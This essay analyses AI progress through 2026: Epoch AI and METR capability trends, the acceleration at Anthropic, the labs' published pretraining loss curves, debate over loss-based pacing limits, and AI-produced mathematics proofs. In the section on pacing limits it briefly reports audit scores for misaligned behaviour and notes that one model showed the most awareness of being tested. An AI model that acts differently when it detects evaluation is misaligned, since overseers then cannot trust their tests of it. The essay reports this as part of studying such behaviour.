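The main capability measures began to rise faster when labs turned to large-scale RL. Epoch AI and METR both found faster progress from some point in 2024, and METR found a further speed-up at Anthropic from late 2025. If the catch-up argument is right, progress at the leading labs should have begun to slow during 2026. The ECI, the measure with the best recent data, shows no sign of that yet.

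### Two dates for one acceleration

Epoch AI analysed 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 times the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose. It tested 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. In that fit, the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

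Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, so Epoch AI used measures that penalise extra parameters. One of them is:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities fitted, L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve, and a lower score is better. The single line scored 48.8 and the two segments scored 43.6. The difference of 5.2 means the data support the two segments e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5, times more strongly. The size and date of the change are less certain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

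In September 2026, Epoch AI instead sorted record-setting models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups and fitted a separate line to each.

| | Data to December 2025 | Data to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Models of December 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Lines | Two segments that must meet | Separate lines for each type of model |
| Start of the faster trend | April 2024 | September 2024 |
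| Slower trend | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster trend | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |

The dates differ largely because the separate lines allow a jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. A continuous fit can't represent a jump, so its steeper segment has to start early enough to make up those 4.7 points by September. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other line in early February 2024. A continuous fit could therefore put the break in the spring even if nothing had changed until September.

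The slopes differ for similar reasons. The earlier analysis includes the steep climb from the 2021 models to GPT-4, which raises its estimate of the old slope. It also counts some of the September jump as part of the new slope. The scores changed slightly between the two analyses, with Gemini 3 Pro, for example, going from 154.0 to 153.1.

Still, progress seems to have sped up before September. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best score rose by 0.3 points. Over the next year, the models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning gained 11 points. Some of this difference may be noise, since GPT-4's score could be off by four or five points either way. But the figure of 6 points a year averages a very slow year and a fast one, so long chains of thought can't explain all of the acceleration. Labs may have been using RL on code before any of them released a reasoning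 model.

### Testing the curves on unseen results

It is easier to fit a curve to old results than to predict new ones. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by their predictions. It used four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual problems.

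For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to the early results, predicted the results of the following six months and recorded the error. It then added the next result to the data and repeated the process. The candidates were a straight line, a line with one possible break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that keep getting steeper.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This goes against the prediction in *A Bear Case* of a "fixed-size improvement", at least for work that a program can check. The main conclusions also held when Epoch AI filled in the days between releases to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

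Several of the five steepening curves did nearly as well as the line with a single break, so the results don't show whether progress sped up once and then held steady or is still accelerating. The study was also a poor test for a gradual slowdown, because Epoch AI did not allow the five curves to flatten and only a break in a line could have shown one.

Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. This exception matters because a program can score WeirdML just as it can score mathematics, so progress on WeirdML should also have sped up if being easy to check were enough. RL may mainly speed up progress on work that resembles its training tasks, which would make the acceleration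 narrower than the ECI suggests. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

The timing also does not prove that RL caused the other three accelerations, because within the same few months labs increased RL, let models think for longer and taught them to write out their reasoning.

### The shortening of METR's doubling time

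Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons double every seven months and noted that growth might have accelerated since 2024. METR then used a larger set of tasks to estimate a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and 6.9-fold at the second, which is about 60% faster in doublings per year. Epoch AI's two-segment fit to METR's data showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

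To check whether the bend depended on a few models, an independent analyst deleted a random fifth of the record-setting models, fitted one line and then two segments to the rest, and repeated this thousands of times. Two segments clearly fitted better, even with a penalty for the extra parameters. The estimated date of the bend was less stable, with half of the estimates falling between late February and early May 2024 but some going back to the start of 2023.

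Most of those dates come before the first reasoning model because horizons had already begun to rise faster by then. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, no model before June 2024 had a horizon above nine minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 19 minutes that month. An updated version, also not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes in October, compared with 22 for the reasoning model o1-preview.

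The trend has continued on tasks that a program can check, according to METR's November 2026 update. But Newsroom America reports that in a METR test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No comparable series of older results exists for such tasks, so nobody can say whether AI is improving at them faster or more slowly than in 2023.

There is also a dispute about whether these horizons describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

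That is a good reason not to take the extrapolated hours literally. It is weaker evidence on whether progress has slowed, because it covers a few months at one company, and staff may give AI messier work as it improves. The extrapolations also go well beyond the range METR can measure reliably.

### A further acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence of another change of slope. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

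The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

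Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Part of the apparent change of slope could be a jump, which is easily mistaken for a lasting speed-up. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, from a new family of models above its Opus line. It scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, a gain that would previously have taken six months. When Mythos Preview was the latest result, a new trend line starting at Opus 4.6 implied a speed-up of more than fourfold.

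Mowshowitz accepts that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models that METR added make this explanation hard to believe, because they continue the faster trend. Adding them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the new model gave 1.69. These fits use few points with large errors, so they can't show that the jump was real. They do suggest that the lasting change may be well short of a doubling.

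### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would still be about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. METR also thinks other causes probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether a striking new result might come from an unusually large increase in training computation, which a company could not keep repeating. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year, though much of its evidence comes from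 tasks with clear answers.

A doubling requires AI to help researchers a great deal. Cotra explains why, treating progress as the product of training computation and better methods. Suppose computation contributes c to the yearly rate of progress and better methods contribute s. If c stays the same while total progress doubles, the contribution of methods has to rise by a factor of:

(2(c + s) − c) / s = 2 + c/s

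If computation used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as methods, methods now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Research also needs experiments, which AI labour can't replace entirely. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computation matter equally, and labour has to grow by the square of the required speed-up. A required speed-up of two to three times, a range that allows for uncertainty about AI's share, therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, Cotra's rough estimate is now about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

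Those figures would be more convincing if other labs showed something similar. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites internal data that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor had risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI were doubling progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should be seeing a large effect too, unless its strategy is entirely different.

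The number of experiments a lab runs is a poor measure of its progress, though the objection has some force. A lab short of computing power can't run many more experiments, however quickly its staff write code, but AI could still help it choose better ones.

### One doubling at each lab

After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In this account, the 2024 acceleration occurred mostly at OpenAI, whose models led the field long enough to set the overall trend. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead.

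On this reading, each lab's pace of progress has doubled once, and the best models have not sped up twice to reach four times the original pace. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling needs that explanation. It could be the same effect of large-scale RL, arriving about a year later.

Popst also argues that the acceleration in the ECI began at least 18 months before AI coding tools were much help to researchers, and that it may be a temporary result of scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. This is a strong argument about 2024, but it doesn't settle what happened in late 2025, when the tools had become much better.

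The rates below are a rough check, calculated from the scores of only the first and last model in each row of Epoch AI's September table.

| Lab | Models | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | September 2024 to April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
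| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

The table supports nostalgebraist on the dates, since the two labs sped up about a year apart. But before its acceleration, Anthropic was already gaining 13 points a year, nearly as many as OpenAI gained after its own. That pace is hard to explain if Anthropic had not yet benefited from large-scale RL. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its slope changed. It may have started RL on time but greatly increased the scale only later, or some of its early progress may have been catching up with OpenAI.

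These rates are also sensitive to the choice of first and last model. If the last row ended with Claude Opus 5 in July instead of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new pace would be 18 points a year, an increase of about 40%. OpenAI's low starting rate depends just as much on beginning with GPT-4, which was exceptionally capable for its time.

METR and nostalgebraist disagree less than they seem to, since METR allows that something other than AI may have started Anthropic's acceleration. RL might have started it, and research done by AI might now sustain it. METR's report quotes an Anthropic researcher who favored an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. The public evidence doesn't rule out either explanation. METR's 80% is a guess, as METR says, but it deserves some weight because METR's staff saw data that nobody else outside Anthropic has seen.

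### What each explanation predicts

If research done by AI is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's curve should keep getting steeper, because better models will do more of the research on their successors. OpenAI should accelerate again as its own models become as useful for research. Cotra writes that, in the extreme case, extrapolating a compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. A straight line for Anthropic through 2027 would count against this explanation, unless research was getting harder about as fast as AI was improving.

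If RL has produced the same effect twice, the slope of Anthropic's line should stay roughly at its new value and not double again. Combined with the catch-up argument, this explanation also predicts a slowdown, and OpenAI should slow first because it started scaling RL sooner. dprkay suspects that the share of training computation spent on RL is already too high to double again.

OpenAI's recent results don't fit that slowdown well. A line through the scores of o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro would reach about 171 by mid-November 2026. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had scored 174. That puts OpenAI about 3 points above its old line. One score this slightly above the line is no evidence of a second acceleration, but if OpenAI's progress had slowed substantially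 at the start of the year, its score should be well below the line by now.

### The curve in late 2026

The best overall score rose less than one point between April and the end of August 2026, from GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7 to the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 reached in June. That left it about 2.5 points below Epoch AI's trend line. The score was still within the 90% range for the next record-setting model, so the apparent downward kink in the curve was not unusual.

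The autumn releases more than closed the gap. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on its release on 9 November. The trend from the September analysis predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore about 6 points above the trend, or five months ahead of it, and at the top of the range.

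These scores show no downward kink. If the pace had halved from the trend line at the start of 2026, from 14 points a year to 7, the best model in November would have scored about 162. At 9 points a year, as in the middle row of the catch-up example, it would have scored between 163 and 164. Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than 10 points above either figure, far more than the usual error in a score, so a slowdown of that size in the ECI is very unlikely to have begun by January. One that began in the summer might not show in the scores yet, and two very good releases are not enough to establish that the curve has bent upward again.

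The ECI also tracks progress per year, so more computation, better pretraining or AI's help with research could be hiding weaker returns to RL.

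## What the labs' pretraining loss curves show

Capability indices combine the effects of pretraining, RL and longer answers. Pretraining loss reflects pretraining alone, because labs measure it on the base model before RL begins. Labs almost never published it until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI released its figures going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic released its own twelve days later.

OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives "chocolate" some probability, p, of coming next. Repeating this for all N tokens of a test text gives:

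log-perplexity = −(1/N)·Σ ln p

A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and a perfectly certain and correct one would score zero.

OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that models have often seen the questions in public tests, or close copies of them, so good results may come from memory.

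### OpenAI's curve

Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then changed little. Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better at prediction. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a disappointing model code-named Orion, at 0.876.

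The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model, both from November 2026. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI published values for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two connected line segments to them, leaving out the unreleased model. In their fit, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

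The ratio is hard to estimate precisely because the old slope is so close to zero. Most of the early decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, the loss fell by only 0.008, and progress in 2026 was about 40 times as fast as in that period. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how little OpenAI's pretraining improved in 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o and o1 also have the same loss, presumably because OpenAI built both on one base model, so the chart has fewer independent points than it appears to.

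Still, the fall in 2026 was larger than the whole decline from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. No reasonable choice of fitting method would remove it.

### Why the loss might have fallen faster

Larger computers are an obvious candidate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 discussion, predicted that gigawatt data centres, such as the one OpenAI uses in Abilene, would be complete in 2026 and would affect models trained through 2027.

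Training GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much computation as training GPT-4, by Ord's estimate, and its loss was 0.034 lower. If every tenfold increase lowered the loss by that much, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss through computation alone would take more than 2,000 times as much as GPT-4.5 used. So OpenAI must also have improved its methods, or GPT-4.5 must have been trained inefficiently.

Anthropic's experience also counts against computation as the main cause. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. 凤凰网 notes that this is below the threshold for frontier models in California's and New York's AI laws. Anthropic's case shows that a lab could stay at the frontier in 2026 without an enormous training run, though it isn't evidence about OpenAI's runs.

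Another explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of unapplied research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied the accumulated ordinary human research, and used its spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

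The loss figures are compatible with a backlog of research progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. If OpenAI's researchers had made steady progress at that rate but couldn't get it into a finished model until 2026, the curve would have been flat and then steep. However, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in April, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Most of the fall came after GPT-5.5, so gw's account depends on the later runs as much as on Spud.

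The explanation with the largest consequences is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from getting more out of the same computation, which would reduce the loss. But models released in early 2026 relied on research from 2025 or before, when AI tools were much weaker, so AI's help explains the autumn models better than the break in February.

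Pachocki seems to expect the largest effect to come later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

Some of the fall could also come from how OpenAI measures loss. Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The small size matters less because OpenAI scores every model on the same code, so if that code is unusually easy, it is easy for all of them.

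OpenAI tested its models on code, which seems a more serious problem. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the dull but useful adjustments labs make. If OpenAI increased that share in 2026, its models would get better at predicting code, but not necessarily at predicting anything else. And if AI agents wrote some of the test code, models trained on similar output would predict it easily.

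OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published values may not allow for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its log-perplexity rises from 0.91 to 0.96. This would have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

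### Data that would separate the explanations

Raschka wants to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. If the curve stayed straight through 2026, more computation would be enough to explain the fall in loss. If the loss fell even at a fixed amount of computation, OpenAI's methods must have improved.

To tell whether the curve is steep because of a backlog of improvements or because of AI's help, outsiders would need to know when researchers found each improvement and how much it reduced the loss. If most of the ideas dated from 2024 and early 2025, that would favour gw's backlog explanation. The next few models will also provide evidence, because a backlog eventually runs out and the curve should then flatten during 2027, whereas AI's help should keep it steep or make it steeper.

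The measurement questions are the easiest to settle. OpenAI could score all 13 models on several kinds of text and report the error per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that an outside organisation could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company's models.

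### Anthropic's curve

The two companies' loss values are not currently comparable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to each lab measuring loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't mean it is three times better at prediction than GPT-6.2 Astra. The yearly falls in loss aren't comparable between labs either, but it is reasonable to ask whether each lab's curve became steeper than it was before.

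METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The rates below use only the loss values 凤凰网 lists for the first and last models in each row. The site dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of that week.

| Models | Period | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 to June 2024 | 0.027 |
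| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview | June 2024 to April 2026 | 0.016 |
| Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5.2 | April to November 2026 | 0.022 |
| Claude Mythos Preview to the best unreleased model | April to November 2026 | 0.043 |

Released models show hardly any acceleration. The steep part of the curve comes from three unreleased models, and including them exaggerates the change because Anthropic plots them before the usual release delays. One of them reached a loss of 0.238 in August, about three months before Fable 5.2 came out with nearly the same value. Moving Mythos Preview back by three months to account for this delay reduces the last rate to 0.030 a year, about one and a half times Anthropic's average before April 2026.

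This partly supports nostalgebraist's view of Anthropic. Anthropic's capability scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025, but its pretraining loss showed no comparable change by April 2026, so much of the extra progress probably came from later stages of training. Large-scale RL would fit that pattern, but so would AI helping researchers improve RL.

OpenAI's pretraining did stall, as some people thought in 2024, but probably more because of the company's own difficulties than because of a lack of human text. OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and o3, while Anthropic's fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and June 2024, although both companies drew on the same internet. Anthropic may have had more room to improve in 2023, and its loss then stayed at 0.279 for three versions of Claude Sonnet. But a worldwide shortage of text should not have eased in 2026, when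 both labs' losses were falling again.

### Capability without better prediction

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was replying to Pachocki's proposal that labs agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what RL adds. The comparison below uses OpenAI's losses and scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index.

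| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o3 was practically no better than GPT-4o at predicting code, but scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 was a clearly better predictor than o3 and scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5.

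Lorica credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show exactly how much, because o3 also reasons for much longer, and longer reasoning doesn't change its log-perplexity either.

The same fall in loss doesn't always raise the score by the same amount either. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points on its own. The score actually rose by 27, even with more than a year of further work on RL.

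OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. In a METR research note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as well as in how well they predict text. Techkoll describes the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than METR's usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, scores can rise quickly while the loss is flat because models are learning to use long answers better. Scores also need not rise faster when the loss falls, if progress in using long answers slows at the same time.

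If the indices rose at about the same rate in 2025 and 2026, but better prediction contributed little in 2025 and a lot in 2026, then the contribution from everything else must have shrunk. We would expect this for RL if the catch-up argument is right. The forecast slowdown may therefore have already happened, hidden by faster progress in pretraining.

I would not put much weight on this yet — the evidence is too thin.

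Nine months is too short for a moderate change in slope to show up reliably in the ECI, and the autumn scores were well above the ECI's trend. The loss on OpenAI's code may also exaggerate how much its models improved at other tasks.

Kaplan also objects that if labs adopted a limit, they could easily make their loss look worse without harming the finished model, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining or the format of the test. Customers don't pay for low loss, so labs would lose almost no revenue by doing this. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. Under a limit, loss curves would be poor evidence about the pace of progress because labs would have a reason to manipulate them.

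A limit would also push labs towards heavier RL on smaller base models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

An agreed limit would also make a slowdown harder to identify. The loss would flatten because of the agreement, while researchers kept finding improvements they couldn't use. Larsen and colleagues warn that progress could then be very fast if a company broke the limit or the limit were relaxed. On a chart, this would look much like OpenAI's curve from 2023 to 2026.

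### Both stages of training improved in 2026

OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025 is the closest thing to a clean test of the forecast. Prediction barely improved, and RL and longer answers became the main sources of progress. The AECI score rose by 22 points in those eleven months. Progress was fast during the switch, but this was also when labs could increase RL most cheaply.

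No such test is possible for 2026, because pretraining began improving again while labs continued to expand RL. Labs added RL to imitation without ever replacing imitation. A sudden change in a capability curve's slope could now come from either stage or from their interaction, since a better base model may also make RL more productive.

According to overfeed.news, a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects pretraining to bring further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Released models would reach that range in April or May 2027 if the slope in METR's fit continued, but not before 2029 at the old slope. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, which is a good reason to treat OpenAI's range as a guess.

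Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, AI progress could continue even if pretraining stalled again.

"Pretraining" may also no longer mean learning from human text. A loss curve doesn't show how much of the training data AI systems wrote. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan lists synthetic data, along with experiments and RL, among the things that still require huge amounts of computation, but this doesn't tell us what share of the data is synthetic. Labs also vary in their use of AI output. Microsoft (2026) rejects distillation, in which a model learns by imitating another model's output, for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 because it holds that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited".

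What the 2026 fall in loss means depends on how much of the new data was synthetic. If most of it came from people, the fall shows that models still had more to learn from imitating people. If much of it was synthetic, pretraining had already begun to move beyond human-derived data while its progress was speeding up. Labs could investigate the synthetic data's effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with that data and one without, and comparing their losses on text written before 2022, when very little online text was written by AI.

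## Progress where AI has passed the best human work

In most fields, models can still learn from people who are better than they are, so their progress there is weak evidence about the human-quality ceiling. Mathematics and theoretical computer science provide better evidence. In late 2026, AI answered questions in both fields that specialists had left open for decades, so it had no human solutions to copy.

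### Two results of late 2026

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, dates from 1965 and takes about N·log N operations for N samples. On 6 October, OpenAI released a method that needs very slightly fewer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, puts the new count at about N·(log N)^0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. For a million samples, this saves far less than one operation out of about 20 million. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the method faster "in some VERY theoretical sense".

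Seven weeks later, OpenAI found the true exponent. The result counts gates, each of which forms a weighted sum of two numbers the circuit already has. For the best possible circuit:

c·N·(log N)^(1/2) ≤ number of gates ≤ C·N·(log N)^(1/2 + ε)

Here c is a fixed positive number, ε can be arbitrarily close to zero, and C depends on ε. The exponent has fallen from 1 to 1/2, and nobody can lower it further.

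The left-hand side seemed harder to prove because a proof has to rule out every possible circuit, including designs nobody has thought of. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that earlier proofs covered only restricted circuits, such as those that never multiply by a number larger than 1. OpenAI's proof shows that a circuit with too few gates would split the Fourier transform into two simple pieces, and that no such split exists. The practical benefit is small. For a million samples, the largest possible saving is a factor of four or five, and the constant C could cancel it.

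OpenAI wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A blogger then rebuilt and rechecked it in about four hours on a personal computer. When the blogger changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3, the checker correctly rejected it.

The second result concerns the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles, like ordinary space, but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of such a space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself, as rotating a ball keeps its axis in place. On 2 December, Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. An internal Claude model had built a counterexample out of many linked blocks.

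*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate checking programs accepted the proof. The auditors also deleted the word "closed" from the formal statement, which makes the statement false, and the proof then failed.

A model that repeated the latest human work on this question would have got it wrong. Two mathematicians had posted papers in 2023 claiming the opposite answer, and one of them, Per Enflo, had solved the problem for a broader class of spaces in the 1980s.

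Outsiders know little about the training behind either result. OpenAI describes the model behind its October release only as an "internal frontier model", and Anthropic's was an unreleased research model. RL on checkable problems probably contributed a lot. In a spring 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*), Pachocki said mathematics had been the "North Star" for OpenAI's reasoning models because it is easy to tell whether a model has solved a problem.

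These models still depended heavily on human work. The formal proofs build on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, and OpenAI's Fourier paper credits earlier improvements by outside contributors. The solutions went beyond human-derived data, but the models that found them started with such data, unlike AlphaGo Zero.

### Whether the pace dropped at expert level

In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. OpenAI later submitted answers to First Proof, a set of research problems, and for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

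Around the start of August, OpenAI announced the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One concerned quantum parallel repetition. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls working on it for a couple of years in graduate school.

The October release was much larger. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, nearly all of which came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

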